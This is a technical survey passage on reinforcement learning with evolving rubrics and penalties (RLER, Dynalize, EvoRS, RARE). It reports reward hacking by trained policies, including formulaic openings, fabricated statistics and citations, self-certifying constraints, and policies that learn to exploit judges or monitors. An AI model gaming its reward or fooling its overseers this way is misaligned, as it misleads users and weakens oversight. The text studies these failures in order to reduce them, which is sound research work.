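To show how unexpected behaviour leads to new criteria, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request to write a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that gives a language model documents to consult before it answers. Training started with one under-specified criterion, which did not cover the form of the answer.

Some of the answers contained Python code. In one example from the paper, the model seems to have taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire. It wrote code that loads a file of survey responses, removes duplicates and looks for similar replies, and wrote that the code "creates a survey" about the topic. The researchers attribute this to a known tendency of Qwen models to reason in code. The rubric writer added negative criteria against the irrelevant code, and fewer answers then contained code than in a run with the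 fixed criterion.

The study shows that the rubric writer can identify a fault that the starting criterion did not mention, and that penalising the fault makes it rarer. But a single vague criterion is a weak baseline. A detailed fixed rubric for a survey paper would probably have given the code a low score without mentioning code. The study also measures how often the penalised behaviour occurs, which doesn't show whether the surveys got better. Under the variance rule, a criterion against code drops out of the buffer once no answer in a group contains code.

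### The full training run

DR Tulu-8B began as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. The researchers first trained it to imitate about 16,000 research sessions and answers, many of them written by GPT-5. This supervised fine-tuning gave the model a basic ability to plan searches and cite sources. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using RLER. GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria during training, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini judged the reports.

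The reinforcement learning took 70 days on 16 GPUs, or about 27,000 GPU hours, compared with 136 GPU hours for the supervised fine-tuning. More GPUs would not have made it faster, because the bottleneck was a limit on how often the training program could call outside services. Calling the rubric writer once for each question at each step adds up to 128,000 calls over the run. The judge's workload was much larger. If a question had five initial criteria and a full buffer, its eight reports needed 80 verdicts. At that rate, each step needed 2,560 verdicts, before counting any new criteria.

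The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is one of the institutions behind the project. Its model card for the finished model, *DR Tulu 8B*, gives the model's scores on four benchmarks for long reports.

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 38.1 | 52.8 | +14.7 |
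| ResearchQA (research questions) | 68.5 | 75.7 | +7.2 |
| DeepResearchBench (general topics) | 39.0 | 45.4 | +6.4 |

Shao and colleagues report that the average rose from 53.9 to 65.6, although the four scores in the first column average 54.5. Either way, this is a large gain of 11 to 12 points. The final average was close to the 64.9 they report for OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial system, in late 2025. Most of the gain came in the first 1,900 steps, which used about 9,700 GPU hours and raised the average to 63.7. The remaining 17,300 GPU hours added 1.9 points.

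Part of the improvement has little to do with rubrics, because the separate citation reward trained the policy directly on citation. The ScholarQA-CS2 score averages four measures, two of which concern citations. The share of citations that support their claims rose by 25.2 points, and the share of claims with adequate citations rose by 20.0. Together, these two measures account for about 11 of the 16 points gained.

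On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, accuracy rose from 75.5% after fine-tuning to 80.1% after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but the released model scores 75.9%. Training at this stage used only long reports, so some decline in short-answer accuracy would not be surprising. Part of the difference may also be noise, because the test used 1,000 sampled questions and live search results, which change from week to week.

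### How much the evolving criteria added

The gain of 11 to 12 points compares the policy before and after reinforcement learning, so it includes everything that reinforcement learning with any reasonable rubric would have achieved. To separate the effects, the researchers ran shorter experiments from two earlier checkpoints. The scores are averages over the same four benchmarks:

| Criteria used in training | Steps | Score before | Score after | Change |
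|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 500 | 55.0 | 53.9 | −1.1 |
| Fixed criteria for each question, written without search | 500 | 55.0 | 55.2 | +0.2 |
| Fixed criteria for each question, written with search | 500 | 55.0 | 56.7 | +1.7 |
| Fixed criteria written with search (second checkpoint) | 650 | 54.2 | 57.3 | +3.1 |
| The same, plus evolving criteria (second checkpoint) | 650 | 54.2 | 58.2 | +4.0 |

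The first three rows show that a better standard helps. With the general rubric, the policy scored lower after training than before. The policy scored 1.5 points higher when the rubric writer had search results than when it wrote criteria from memory, even though neither set of criteria changed during training.

Letting the criteria evolve added 0.9 points, as the last two rows show. Fixed criteria had already produced 3.1 points of the 4.0-point gain. Evolving criteria improved ScholarQA-CS2 by 1.7 points, DeepResearchBench by 1.2 and ResearchQA by 0.9, but lowered HealthBench by 0.4. In the conference version of the paper, training without evolving criteria lowers scores by up to 2 points.

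Differences this small are hard to interpret from one run of each kind. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 twice through the same search pipeline, its scores on individual HealthBench questions differed by 17.1 points on average. These differences largely cancel out across 900 questions, but by a rough calculation they can still shift the overall score by about 0.7 points. Variation between training runs would add to that.

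On the other hand, the experiment may have been too short to show the full benefit. Shao and colleagues expect the gap to widen with longer training, as the policy finds new information and the criteria are updated to reflect it. If the 650-step runs drew on all 9,000 or so questions, each question came up only two or three times, so its criteria had little chance to evolve. In the full run, each came up about 14 times. But there was no equally long run with fixed criteria, so the size of the gap after 4,000 steps is unknown.

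The evolving run also used more criteria per question than the fixed run, and its rubric writer read the policy's reports before writing criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria. As with OnlineRubrics, a fairer fixed baseline would write the criteria once, from eight reports by the fine-tuned model that training starts from, and keep them unchanged. The paper doesn't include such a run or compare RLER with other evolving methods, though Li and colleagues later used RLER as a baseline for EvoRS.

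The experiments also don't show that evolving criteria reduce reward hacking overall. When the researchers started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, without supervised fine-tuning, the policy earned a higher training reward than the fine-tuned one but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the benchmarks measure different qualities and that the policy may have learned to score well with GPT-4.1-mini in ways the benchmarks' judges did not reward. Re-scoring the reports from both runs on the training criteria with stronger judges would help distinguish these explanations.

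## Adding penalties for exploits of a learned reward model (Dynalize)

The methods described so far revise written criteria, but a preference reward model stores its criteria in its weights, so it has no text to revise. Dynalize, introduced by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. During training, a language model reads the policy's answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes penalties for them.

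### Why keep a reward model that can be exploited

A rubric covers only what its author thought to write down. Baldo and colleagues argue that a preference reward model can pick up qualities that are hard to put into words, which matters in tasks such as counselling and fiction. But the reward model's mistakes are just as hard to list. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with the general finding that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger one.

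The reward model that Baldo and colleagues used for fiction shows where such errors come from. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained it on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the better one. It picked the more popular story in 78% of new human-written pairs. They then had it rank machine-written stories and asked people to compare the highest- and lowest-ranked story for each prompt. People chose the highest-ranked story only 57% of the time. Individual readers' choices vary more than vote totals, so the model's errors may not explain the whole drop. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a reward-model generalization gap.

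Length is one example. Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs so that longer stories did not win more often, but they also excluded every story above 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. If a policy starts writing 2,500-word stories, the reward model will score them even though its training data included no reader judgments of stories that long.

### How penalties enter and leave the reward

Dynalize computes the reward for an answer y to an input x at training step t as

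$$r_t(x,y)=r_{RM}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in B_t}h_j(x,y)$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score and B_t is the buffer, the list of penalties active at that step. A judge sets h_j to 1 if the answer shows the behaviour that penalty j describes, and to 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 0.5 in the experiments.

Every five steps, the proposer, a large model called GLM 5.2, receives 32 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It also receives the current penalties, each rollout's reward-model score, and a label showing whether that score was above or below the group's average. The proposer looks for flaws in the rollouts that scored above average, because training already discourages the others. A candidate penalty needs supporting examples from at least two groups. Another model call then discards the candidate if an active penalty already covers it. Each round adds at most one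 penalty. A penalty leaves the buffer of active penalties when none of the sampled rollouts in a step trigger it.

The two-group rule filters out quirks of a single prompt, but it delays discovery. If a habit appears independently in 1% of answers, the sample contains it in two or more groups only about 4% of the time. If it appears in 10% of answers, the figure is 84%. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent a habit from starting, since the proposer has to see it first.

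The proposer works in the background while training continues with the current list, and the updated list applies from the next batch. This doesn't slow training down, so Baldo and colleagues could use a large model for the proposer. The proposer reads about 40 samples over a run of 200 steps, while the judge has to check all 512 rollouts at every step, more than 100,000 in total. For the judge, they therefore used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which checks a rollout against the whole list in one call.

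In the following invented example, the judge flags answer A for two penalties and the other three answers for none. Each advantage is just the answer's score minus the group's average, as in the experiments.

| Answer | Reward-model score | Advantage without penalties | Reward after penalties | Advantage after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +0.6 | 1.0 | −0.15 |
| B | 1.5 | +0.1 | 1.5 | +0.35 |
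| C | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | +0.05 |
| D | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.25 |

Training now discourages A instead of reinforcing it. It also slightly reinforces C, because the penalties lower the group's average from 1.4 to 1.15. If all four answers had triggered the same two penalties, each would have lost 1.0 and the advantages would not have changed. A penalty therefore has no effect in a group where every answer shares the habit, so it is important to catch habits before they become universal.

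The loss used to fit a preference reward model relates the difference between two answers' scores to the predicted probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring one. A lead of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%. Each penalty subtracts 0.5, so one penalty cancels that lead, and two cancel a lead of 1, which corresponds to 73%. If a habit raises an answer's score by more than 0.5, it still increases the total reward after one penalty.

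Unlike the positive criteria in OnlineRubrics, penalties can't reward a policy for adding text. RLER uses both penalties and positive criteria. The judge's errors also have different effects with penalties. If the judge misses a flaw, the reward model's score stands, but if it flags a flaw that isn't there, a good answer loses reward.

### Results in counselling and story writing

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each task, once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. In the counselling task, the policy writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The 10,000 training conversations and the reward model are both private. The researchers fitted this reward model to preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. In the writing task, the policy writes short stories for the 12,414 training prompts from LitBench, and the LitBench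 model provides the reward.

They tested saved copies of the counselling policy on the benchmark from *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). The policy talks with simulated patients, and a judge rates five aspects of each conversation from 1 to 6. For stories, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, in which a judge scores 96 stories on 22 criteria and the result is converted to a 0–100 scale.

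| Task | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Reward-model score over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Stopping training at the peak could avoid much of that loss, but Dynalize's average benchmark score late in training still beats the unpenalised run's best checkpoint, by 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in stories.

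Dynalize slowed the decline but didn't stop it. At step 200, the penalised policies were 0.12 and 1.6 points below their best checkpoints, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 for the unpenalised ones. Some of each drop would be expected even without a real decline, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck.

In counselling, about half of Dynalize's late lead comes from one aspect, AI-specific communication quality, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Dynalize leads by 1.14 points on this aspect and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four, with the smallest lead on clinical accuracy and competence. The penalties improved how the policy talks to patients more than they improved its clinical judgment.

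### The habits that spread

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It also rose under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered such openings. In the writing task without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

OpenAI had a similar problem in its released models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that models from GPT-5.1 onward increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors because of an unintended reward in training for a "Nerdy" personality setting. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other settings. OpenAI removed the faulty reward. This is less practical with a preference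 reward model, because the fault is mixed up with everything else that reward model has learned.

A goblin or an "Okay" is harmless in one answer and becomes a problem only when it recurs across many answers. A judge that reads one answer at a time can't detect this repetition. The proposer can, but it has to write a rule that the judge can apply to a single answer. The rule for "Okay" penalises casual filler before a question, even in replies where such an opening would be fine. None of the 15 story penalties mentions "galactic". The closest one targets stories that raise the stakes to a cosmic or planetary scale far beyond what the prompt implies.

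Habits also appeared in the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59% when the policy trained on the reward model alone. The reward model doesn't score the reasoning directly, but training on a high-scoring story also makes the reasoning before it more likely. Naming the forum may also have helped the policy write stories that the forum's readers would upvote. This concerns Baldo and colleagues because people monitor models by reading their reasoning, and repetitive reasoning may be less informative.

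To see how far the habits had spread, the researchers checked replies to 1,000 new conversations against all 20 penalties from the counselling run. More than 90% of the unpenalised policy's replies triggered at least one penalty, and its replies triggered over four on average. The penalised policy's replies averaged fewer than two. The same judge was used to train the policy to avoid these penalties, so the count would also fall if the policy had learned to get around the judge. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the replies improved.

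Some rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates to the end. These included asking several questions at once, opening with filler, and crediting patients with insights they hadn't expressed. In one printed conversation, a patient says that irritation "kinda took over". The unpenalised policy begins with "Okay", reviews the patient's week and proposes three exercises. The penalised policy begins with "Got it" and asks what the patient did, said or felt. Its reply is much shorter and easier to answer, but still opens with filler.

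Some of the penalties also overlap, although a model call is supposed to prevent this. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why something matters or how a technique works, so the policy had fewer than 20 distinct bad habits. If two of these five were active together, one such explanation could be penalized by 1.0 instead of 0.5. If the earlier ones had already left the buffer, the habit must have returned.

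### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Scoring one reply at a time might cause some of the repetition, because the reward model is not given the policy's earlier replies. Baldo and colleagues therefore ran the counselling task with up to four policy replies per rollout and a language model playing the patient. The reward model could then give a lower score to a fourth reply that opened with "Okay" like the previous three. The reward was the average score of the replies, minus 0.5 for each distinct penalty that any of them triggered. Without penalties, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, whereas with penalties the MindEval score stayed high. The proposer wrote 13 penalties in this run, some for the same habits as before, such as asking several questions at once.

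In the other experiment, the researchers tried to repair the reward model. They used answers from the earlier training to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected answer to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so training samples. Its accuracy on their test set was 78.61%, practically the same as the original's 78.48%.

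A policy trained on the new reward model alone showed the same rise and fall on MindEval. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new exploits even after developers correct specific biases. They say the penalties from this run mostly differed from the earlier ones. But at least six of the 15 closely match earlier penalties. These six target long explanations of clinical reasons, long restatements of the patient's words, questions with built-in options, and several questions in one reply. The new reward model may therefore have kept rewarding some habits that the extra pairs were meant to correct.

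Overall test accuracy doesn't show whether the correction worked. A more direct test would use new pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of these habits and count how often each reward model prefers the better one. The researchers also retrained only once, whereas *DeepSeekMath* updated its reward model repeatedly. Their result shows that one round of extra data did not prevent hacking, but it doesn't show whether regular retraining could. Still, Dynalize has the practical advantage of needing neither a new reward model nor a restart of training.

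### Who judged the results

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so the penalties could have steered the policy toward GLM 5.2's preferences. For counselling, the researchers also had Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rate the same conversations. Dynalize's late lead was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2, so bias in GLM 5.2's ratings doesn't explain the lead. The researchers report no such check for the stories.

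Several of Dynalize's story penalties are matters of taste. One targets stories in which a late revelation turns a character's harmful act into a heroic one. Fein and colleagues read a sample of LitBench story pairs and found that the preferred stories often had an unexpected twist. The penalty covers only one kind of twist, which many readers may find unearned, but no person reviewed the penalties before they took effect. The proposer's judgment can therefore override the reward model, which is supposed to define quality in Dynalize.

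MindEval has better support as a measure of counselling, though it is still a proxy for patient outcomes. Pombal and colleagues developed it with clinical psychologists and compared its original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with four of them. The judge agreed with the psychologists' average rating about 67% of the time on which of two systems had done better with the same simulated patient. Individual psychologists agreed with the average of the other three 59% to 68% of the time. The simulated patients shared more openly and accepted suggestions more readily than real people tend to, and the benchmark leaves out crises such as an imminent risk of self-harm. The best of twelve general models scored 3.83 on MindEval. Baldo and colleagues' policy scored 3.84, but they used a different judge and patient simulator, so the scores don't show that it matched that model.

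Most of the researchers behind Dynalize work at Sword Health, as do the creators of MindEval. Sword Health's *Sword Launches Dawn, Bringing World-Class AI Mental Health Support to Everyone, Instantly* (2026) advertises an AI mental health product built on the company's own model, so the company has a commercial interest in the method. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment without its conversations and reward model, but the writing experiment is easier to check because its prompts and reward model are public.

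### Whether the penalties had to evolve

Baldo and colleagues compare evolving penalties with no penalties at all, so their experiments don't separate the benefit of having penalties from the benefit of updating them. Some of the habits were predictable, since the proposer's instructions already listed padding, stacked questions, formulaic openings and closings, and templated structure as examples of reward hacking. A fixed set of penalties for these four habits, active from the first step, would have been a simple control.

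Fixed penalties can work well when developers know in advance which habit they want to discourage. The developers of Mellum2, a language model, reduced the reward for correct answers that contained phrases such as "wait" and "let me think". In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the average mathematics answer had 7.3 such phrases without the penalty and 0.6 with it. Part of the drop came from shorter answers, since the rate per 1,000 characters fell less steeply, from 0.75 to 0.21. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses a fixed rule that reduces the reward for successful answers when they are much longer than a reference length for their group. A similar length penalty might have produced part of Dynalize's gain in counselling. The unpenalised policy wrote longer replies, and Pombal and colleagues found that telling models to keep each turn under four sentences raised their average score.

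A fixed list is less likely to include a word such as "galactic", or habits that emerge late in training. Rerunning the training with Dynalize's final list from the start would show how much the timing of the penalties matters. The same test would show how much timing matters for Meta Policy Optimization.

The researchers report no repeated runs with different random seeds. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of remedies for reward hacking in a coding task, found that running several seeds is critical for judging how well a remedy works. Dynalize did better in all four of its comparisons (counselling, stories, longer conversations and the retrained reward model), so chance is unlikely to explain its overall advantage, but the size of the gain is less certain.

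*Steering RL Training* also found that when monitors were less accurate, using them to penalize answers harmed coding performance more than using them to screen out suspicious answers. In some cases, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which subtracts a score for suspected cheating from the reward for writing code, measured how much reward honest solutions lost because they were wrongly suspected. Baldo and colleagues report no comparable figure. They could get one by running their judge on the replies that psychologists preferred and having psychologists review each penalty it applied.

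## Revising the whole reward computation (EvoRS)

Dynalize subtracted penalties from a reward, using the same formula throughout training. EvoRS, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, lets a language model revise any part of the reward calculation while the policy trains: the criteria, the way the judge scores them, and the formula that combines the scores. They argue that a good new criterion can have little effect if the rest of the calculation outweighs it.

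Their example is an answer that contains unsupported statistics. Suppose a judge rates answers from 0 to 1 on six criteria and averages the ratings (the scores here are invented for illustration). Answer A, which contains made-up statistics, gets 0.80 on every criterion, and the honest answer B gets 0.70. A seventh criterion is then added that requires support for all figures. The judge gives A 0.20 on this criterion and B 0.70.

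| Reward | A (made-up statistics) | B (honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six criteria | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average of seven criteria | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average of six, multiplied by a penalty score | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The judge applies the new criterion correctly, but A still scores higher because one low rating in seven barely lowers the average. B gains nothing from its honesty, which is realistic because EvoRS instructs the judge not to give high ratings for merely avoiding errors. In the last row, the judge adds up the severities of the flaws it finds to get a total S, and the penalty score is (101.5 − 5S)/100. A total of 6 gives 0.715, which puts A well behind. Giving the seventh criterion more than 1.2 times the weight of the others would also put B ahead, but that too changes how the scores are combined.

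Other work supports the point about how criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how edits to medical answers changed the reward before any training. Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under a weighted sum, but lowered it by 0.3 when groups of the same criteria had to be met together. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, so that meeting optional criteria can't make up for the failure. Both methods choose their formula before training, so they show the value of a better standard but not of changing it during training.

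### Four ways to turn a judgment into a score

Li and colleagues compare four scoring mechanisms, each with its own weakness:

| Mechanism | What the judge does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Rates each criterion from 0 to 1 | Ratings bunch together as answers improve |
| Checklist | Marks each requirement as met or unmet | Answers of different quality pass the same items and tie |
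| Flaw penalty | Deducts points for flaws it finds | Harmless features cost good answers points |
| Pairwise | Picks the better of two answers | The score depends on the other answer, and sometimes on the order |

They applied these mechanisms to sets of 20 writing answers, one set for each kind of behaviour. Answers with fabricated authority, such as invented citations or laws, averaged 0.958 on the checklist and 0.423 under the flaw penalty. On the continuous scale they averaged 0.709, slightly above the average of about 0.68 for all 128 answers in the analysis, so continuous scoring did not mark them as worse than the rest. The checklist was better at catching answers that left out something the prompt had asked for, which it gave an average of 0.717.

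These weaknesses are only tendencies. The researchers list bunched ratings as the main risk of continuous scoring, but in one of their runs the checklist had the bigger problem by step 120. The share of groups in which every answer got the same score had risen from 19% to 53% with the checklist and fallen from 50% to 34% with continuous scoring. Yes-or-no verdicts also did worse in *SERPO* (2026), another method with evolving rubrics. Using them in place of the judge's probabilities lowered the HealthBench score by 6%, because borderline answers tied.

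### How a revision is proposed and adopted

EvoRS represents the reward as a graph, a set of steps connected by arrows that never loop back. Some steps score an answer and others combine scores. The graph starts as a single step that rates every answer on the same fixed criteria.

Every five training steps, a designer model (GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex) examines recent rollouts and their scores from each step of the graph. It first has to find the cause of a failure. If four answers to the same prompt get nearly equal scores, the criteria may be too general to distinguish them, which calls for new criteria. The judge may also be giving different answers scores within a narrow range, which calls for a different scoring mechanism. If the evidence doesn't show a cause, the designer leaves the reward unchanged.

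The designer then proposes several alternative repairs. It can only add, edit or remove steps, or change where the calculation starts. The graph may have at most ten steps, and the designer may not replace the main continuous scorer with another kind.

In the replay step, the current graph and every candidate score the same answers. By default, the program takes these from 12 recent groups of rollouts: three with low scores, three with high scores, three with widely varying scores and three chosen at random. EvoRS rejects a candidate if it fails to run, does clearly worse on a set of reliability measures, or gives scores too close together for GRPO to use. Among the rest, it adopts the one that best repairs the diagnosed fault without lowering the scores of sound answers or making them harder to tell apart. If no candidate improves on the current graph, EvoRS keeps that graph. The designer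 also keeps a record of adopted and rejected changes for later rounds.

In one writing run, the designer found high-scoring answers that contained word-count tags and leftover template text. At step 15 it added a penalty whose score multiplies the rest of the reward, as in the last row of the first table. At step 55 it added a rule against unfilled placeholders, which the first penalty had missed. Other proposals failed in replay. A stricter penalty for generic padding, proposed at step 50, brought the scores of different answers closer together. A penalty for mixed writing systems, proposed at step 60, also penalized ordinary technical text.

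### What replay can miss

Because every version scores the same answers, any difference in scores comes from the reward and not from a change in the policy. Replay also exposes errors in how the reward's parts are connected. At step 90 of a writing run, it revealed that a setting the designer tried always counted an empty list of flaws as a perfect score.

Replay can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes in both versions. Suppose the judge takes invented citations for real ones, and the designer proposes a criterion that rewards specific sources. The score of an honest answer might go from 0.65 to 0.64, and that of an answer with invented citations from 0.68 to 0.74. Training would then push harder toward invention, even though the wider gap, 0.10 instead of 0.03, makes the reward look more informative. The designer also reads the answers and might notice the problem, but its tools cover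 only rollouts, score records and the graph, so it can't look up whether a source exists.

The replayed answers also come from a policy trained on earlier rewards, so a loophole in the new reward may not show until the policy has trained on that reward. Li and colleagues therefore treat replay as a way to choose between versions and do not claim that it proves the policy will improve.

As a separate check on whether the rewards rank answers in the right order, three language models ranked 480 groups of four answers without seeing the rewards. At most checkpoints, EvoRS agreed with these rankings more than the other methods. This is useful evidence because the rankings did not come from the training judge. But one of the three models was GPT-5.4, which was also the designer, and on the 20 groups that people also ranked, the models' consensus matched the human order for 71% of pairs, compared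 with 50% for guessing.

### Results in writing and roleplay

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps, on 944 synthetic writing prompts or 5,000 roleplay prompts. Every method used the same GRPO settings and the same judge, Qwen3.5-27B. Two baselines had fixed rubrics. RLAIF used one rubric for the whole task, and RaR, the method of Gunjal and colleagues, used one for each prompt. RLER added criteria drawn from the policy's current answers. OpenRS, from *Open Rubric System* (2026), compared answers in pairs, using criteria written for each pair.

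The researchers tested writing with WritingBench and roleplay with CoSER, both scored out of 100. Three models that had supplied no training reward judged the results. A separate audit counted hacking and coverage failures, using categories that the researchers had fixed before comparing the methods. In writing, hacking meant fabricating authority, stating in the answer that it met the requirements, or improving one visible quality while doing the task worse. Coverage failures were definite faults such as unfilled templates or the wrong kind of text.

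| Writing | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Average | Hacking | Coverage failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.8 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 7.7% | 27.8% |
| RLAIF | 49.0 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 13.8% | 21.8% |
| RaR | 49.4 | 63.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 29.5% |
| RLER | 49.7 | 62.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 11.0% | 23.9% |
| OpenRS | 49.9 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 10.1% | 31.1% |
| EvoRS | 50.0 | 63.8 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 6.5% | 19.9% |

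For roleplay, the audit measured one kind of hacking, padding with generic drama, as a rate per conversation turn. The coverage failures included stepping out of character, contradicting the scene and deciding the user's actions.

| Roleplay | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Average | Hacking | Coverage failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.1 | 67.0 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
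| RLAIF | 56.9 | 68.2 | 54.6 | 59.9 | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| RaR | 56.9 | 68.6 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| RLER | 56.2 | 67.1 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| OpenRS | 54.0 | 67.5 | 54.3 | 58.6 | 8.8% | 15.5% |
| EvoRS | 62.2 | 71.4 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 5.3% | 10.0% |

EvoRS came first under every judge, but its lead in writing was small. It scored 0.45 points higher than RaR on average, winning on 502 prompts and losing on 463. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the EvoRS policy only 0.2 points above the untrained one.

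EvoRS has a much larger lead in roleplay. It beat RaR in 145 of 194 conversations, and all four baselines scored below the untrained model on average. EvoRS also did better on simple text counts, which involve no judge. The share of repeated sentences was 7.0% before training, 15.8% with RaR, 23.1% with RLER and 1.1% with EvoRS. RaR's conversations were about 50% longer than the untrained model's, while EvoRS's were about the same length.

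With a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, EvoRS improved the roleplay score by 1.8 points over the untrained model, compared with 4.8 for the smaller policy. Two of CoSER's ratings, for how human the characters seem and how good the storyline is, fell below those of the untrained model. Li and colleagues interpret a similar pattern in RaR's results as a symptom of over-optimising a fixed reward.

Some of EvoRS's lead over RLER and OpenRS may come from a more capable designer, because GPT-5.4 designed its rewards, whereas the 27B judge wrote the new criteria for the other two. The RLER baseline also lacked the stronger rubric writer and the search results that DR Tulu used with RLER.

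The hacking figures also call for caution. The researchers say they withheld the audit's categories from the designer, but under the guidance they describe for writing, it treats "fabricated authority, constraint self-certification, and dimension coupling" as hacking. These closely match the audit's three categories. Even if that guidance emerged during training, the designer was looking for nearly the same faults that the audit counted. The audit labels themselves seem sound, though, because human majority labels on 60 outputs agreed with two of the auditing models about 90% of the time.

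### The same contest on video scripts

*RARE* compared fixed and evolving rubrics on another task, writing video scripts, and trained each method with four random seeds. Its own method replaces a criterion only when every current answer to the prompt gets full marks on it, and keeps all the others. The new criterion can reward a desired quality or target a flaw seen in the answers. GPT-5.4 scored the final scripts out of 100:

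| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 63.7 |
| One fixed rubric for each video type | 72.8 |
| Meta Policy Optimization | 71.6 |
| One fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| RLER | 70.4 |
| RARE, new criteria reward qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, new criteria target flaws | 75.8 |

Both borrowed evolving methods did worse than fixed rubrics, as RLER did in the EvoRS experiments. In each study, researchers with a rival method had adapted the evolving methods to a new task, so those methods may be better than the results suggest. Still, the results show that changing the criteria does not reliably help. According to the paper, a revision can remove useful criteria, which RARE's rule is meant to prevent.

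RARE gained 3.8 points over fixed prompt-level rubrics by changing only the criteria, while the scoring and the sum stayed the same. This is relevant to the central claim of EvoRS because it shows that changing criteria can be enough on some tasks. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the scripts, but blind human comparisons also favoured the flaw-targeting version.

### Holding the final reward fixed

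Li and colleagues tested whether the reward has to change during training by taking the final graph from an EvoRS run and using it unchanged throughout a new run. They also tested a version that could revise only criteria, and three versions that each lacked one part of the search for revisions. RLAIF belongs in the same table because EvoRS starts from its reward.

| Reward during training | WritingBench | Roleplay | Writing hacking | Roleplay hacking | Roleplay coverage failures |
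|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reward, fixed (RLAIF) | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Final reward, fixed | 56.3 | 60.6 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Only criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 | 6.0% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| Without choosing among candidates | 57.0 | 62.5 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Without rejecting updates | 56.8 | 63.9 | 5.4% | 8.0% | 10.5% |
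| Without memory of past revisions | 56.9 | 62.4 | 8.5% | 6.2% | 11.2% |

The sequence of revisions improved quality far more than the final reward did alone. In roleplay, full EvoRS scored 5.8 points higher than training with the starting reward held fixed. Training with the final reward held fixed gained only 0.7 points, or 12% of that improvement. In writing, where full EvoRS gained much less, the fixed final reward achieved 4% of the gain. The final rubric in *MetaRubric* likewise achieved only a small part of the full method's gain.

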